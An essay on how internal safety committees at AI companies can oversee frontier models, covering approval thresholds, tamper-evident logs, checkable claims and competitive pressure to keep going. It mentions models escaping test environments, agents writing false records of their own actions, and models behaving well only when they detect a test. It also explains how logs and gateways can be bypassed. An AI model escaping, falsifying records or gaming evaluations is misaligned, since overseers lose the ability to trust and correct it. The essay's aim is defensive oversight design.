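Researchers who study how companies use their own AI models internally have proposed two bodies to oversee that use. A technical team would check daily who is using a model, for what purpose and with what access. An oversight board, with members from inside and outside the company, would make the larger decisions. This division is sensible because the team can act quickly while the board is more independent. But the board would depend on the team for most of its information, just as existing committees depend on management.

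No committee can approve each of a million runs. It can approve general conditions for ordinary work and require individual consent for a few decisions:

| Stage | Decisions that could need the committee's consent |
|---|---|
| Training | Starting the largest planned run, or resuming one after serious misbehaviour |
| Testing | Switching off safeguards, or restarting after an escape |
| Internal use | Letting a new model change company software or help to train its successor |
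| Release | Making the model available to customers |

OpenAI already uses some thresholds that a committee could adopt. It requires its new monitoring for any reinforcement learning or test with tools that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also setting severity thresholds for misbehaviour during training, which determine whether staff contain the model at once, fix the problem during the run or fix it before the next one. The committee could ask to be told immediately whenever staff contain a model, and to approve the restart.

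Managers may try to stay below any such threshold, for example by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. Members can reduce this risk by defining a run by its purpose and total computing power. They also have to accept some delay to research. A committee that approved a risky test will find it harder to criticise the company if the test goes wrong.

The SSC may already have the right to approve such decisions, depending on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security" in its agreement with California.

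### Records the committee can rely on

AI systems produce more and more of the evidence that a committee sees. Agents log their own actions, and other models read the logs and write the summaries. Some records produced by AI agents have already proved false. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

Committee members can start by asking for claims they can check, instead of accepting statements like "our agent is safe." Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a checkable claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

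Suppose management tells the committee that nobody restarts a paused run without approval. The committee could check a more specific claim, such as that under version 3 of the restart policy, a committee member approved every restart in October before it began. Members could compare the restarts in the company's scheduling system with their own list of approvals. A single restart without an approval would contradict the claim. To confirm it, they would need to match every restart to an approval and have evidence that the scheduling records are complete. If a week of those records is missing and the rest match, they cannot determine whether the claim is true.

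The records should come from different sources. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. Someone who read only the agent's log would think the email had the required approval.

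Tamper-evident logs make it harder to change a record unnoticed. In a typical design, each entry includes a short code that software calculates from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Someone who controls the entire log may be able to recalculate all the codes. To guard against this, a committee could receive the latest code, a single line of text, every day. Its staff could later use it to check that nobody had rewritten the earlier entries.

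Such a log shows whether anyone has altered the entries, but not whether any are missing, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no broken code. Zhao therefore recommends checking the log against one that the agent does not write.

A network gateway that outgoing messages have to pass through can keep a log of this kind. It will miss anything that leaves by another route, so the engineers also have to test whether such routes exist. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would prove a particular claim.

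The committee's staff can check AI-written summaries by comparing a random sample with the original records. If they find no serious errors in 60 summaries, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 5%, since a 5% rate would produce at least one about 95% of the time. People, or at least a model from another developer, should make the comparison, to avoid the bias towards the attackers that affected the AI readers in the July investigation.

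### Models that recognise tests

Accurate test records can still mislead if the model detected that it was being tested. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. It warned that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Suppose members believe there is a 10% chance that a model would break important rules if it thought nobody was checking. The company runs a test that catches 80% of such models and never fails a sound one. The model passes:

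| Unsafe models that recognise the test and behave well | Chance that this model is unsafe after it passes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Half | 6.3% |
| All | 10% |

In the last row, the committee learns nothing from the test. Members who do not know which row applies should treat a pass as much weaker evidence than a failure, because a model has little reason to misbehave only when it is being watched.

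Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real tasks or by hiding test cases among ordinary work. The committee can also ask for evidence from normal internal use, where there are fewer signs of a test, and for an estimate of how often the model recognised the tests. That estimate will probably be too low if it relies on the model's written reasoning, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

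### Evidence that members may not understand

Schuett and colleagues think that most members of an ethics board will lack the specialised knowledge needed to review a company's risk management, and that part-time members may also lack the time. Written approvals do not solve this problem because, as Zhao notes, records cannot show what the approver understood.

Members do not need to repeat the engineers' work, though. They can make the company responsible for convincing them. One format is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that safety cases for advanced AI typically use:

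- the model is not capable of causing the harm
- safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it
- the model is unlikely to try.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the easiest of these for a non-specialist to follow, but it is unavailable to a company that can no longer rule that ability out, as happened at OpenAI in August with Astra's cyber abilities. The company must then rely on its safeguards, which raises the earlier questions about monitors and logs, or on the model's good behaviour, which is hard to establish if the model recognises tests. The evidence therefore becomes harder to judge as mistakes become more serious.

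Members also need a standard for judging the evidence, and companies rarely provide a good one. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A committee could ask for a limit before testing begins, such as no more than one successful escape in 10,000 attempts, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result.

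Outside experts can help, particularly if the committee hears from two who disagree. If neither they nor the company's engineers can explain why a restart would be safe, the committee can refuse to allow it. This will sometimes delay a safe system because the evidence for its safety is complicated. That would be too strict for an ordinary product, but it seems reasonable for a model that has already broken out of a test environment.

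### Stopping while competitors carry on

Even an expert committee with complete and accurate records may hesitate to order a stop because of the cost and delay. OpenAI says its new security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) compares the decision to pause to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 0 if neither does. If only one pauses, it loses 4 and its rival gains 5. Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so neither pauses even though both would prefer a joint pause.

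A committee controls only one of the two companies. If it orders a pause and the rival continues, the committee's company loses 4. Members who think their company is more careful than its rivals may decide that pausing would make the world less safe.

But these numbers leave out the harm a company could suffer from its own accident. If continuing brings an expected loss of more than 4 from accidents, pausing is better even if the rival continues. This may partly explain why OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. Companies can evidently tolerate a short pause after an embarrassing failure, but nobody knows whether one would accept a six-month pause over a danger that has not yet materialised.

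Competition can also change the rules a committee applies. In a July 2026 review for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A committee that followed such a policy could approve a dangerous release because a rival had already made a similar one.

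Many people at AI companies say they need outside help to slow development. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that the signatories acknowledge no company can realistically slow down alone. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls racing ahead no matter what "absurd" given the stakes.

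### Disagreement about what committees can achieve

Schuett and colleagues are among the more hopeful about internal and advisory bodies. They argue that a well-designed board can reduce risk, because a release is one of the best points to prevent harm and no single safeguard is perfect. Even a company that assesses its models carefully, they say, could benefit from another layer of review. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

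The SSC's two formal delays are the best evidence for this view. The main evidence against it is that, as far as anyone knows, the committee did not hear in time about the problems that led to the July break-in. Supporters can reply that the SSC lacked staff, early reports and clear authority over testing, so the case only shows what happens to a poorly equipped committee. That is fair, but no AI company has yet given a committee everything it would need, so this view remains largely untested.

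A committee also needs members who are willing to use their powers, because good staff and complete logs would not help if the members never wanted to say no. Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five trustees to oversee Anthropic was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Others think a company's own safeguards can only supplement outside rules. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta's responsible AI team, told a hearing in 2024 that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth", according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, hopes laws requiring tests before release will lead to broader regulation. Stelling and colleagues do not rule out that company policies can be useful, but conclude that without binding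 commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether those policies are adequate.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also want outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release, even though they already have internal committees. But scrutiny just before release would come too late for a model that escapes during testing, the same weakness the SSC had in July.

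A more cynical view is that committees mainly lend legitimacy to companies that would do much the same without them. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for ethics principles that serve mainly as public relations, and a powerless committee could serve the same purpose. Critics usually direct this charge at companies' safety campaigns in general. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts, analysts and former government evaluators who told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. In the same article, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons.

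Some critics go further and argue that a company cannot stay at the frontier without putting profit first, because investors and suppliers of computing power have too much influence over it. On this view, even a sincere committee will eventually approve whatever the company needs to keep up. The weakened commitments to pause fit this argument well, but OpenAI's two-week pause and the SSC's delays fit it less well, though a defender of the argument could say that the company sacrificed too little in these cases for them to be a real test.

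A committee can help answer the cynics' charge by publishing how often it has refused or delayed something, how long each delay lasted and whether management had already planned to wait. It can leave out technical details that would help attackers. If after several years the list includes no decision that required the company to give anything up, the cynics are probably right about that committee.

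The evidence so far best supports the view that committees need outside rules to back them up. A company can give its committee staff, separate logs and authority over restarts on its own, but it cannot make its competitors stop. Governments, however, are slow, often know less about the technology than the companies do, and may not want to act. President Trump, for example, has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". When governments do act, their inspectors will depend on many of the same logs and engineers as the committee does. Inspectors are also unlikely to be available to approve a restart on a Sunday morning, so the rules would work better if they required each developer to have an independent body available to make that decision.
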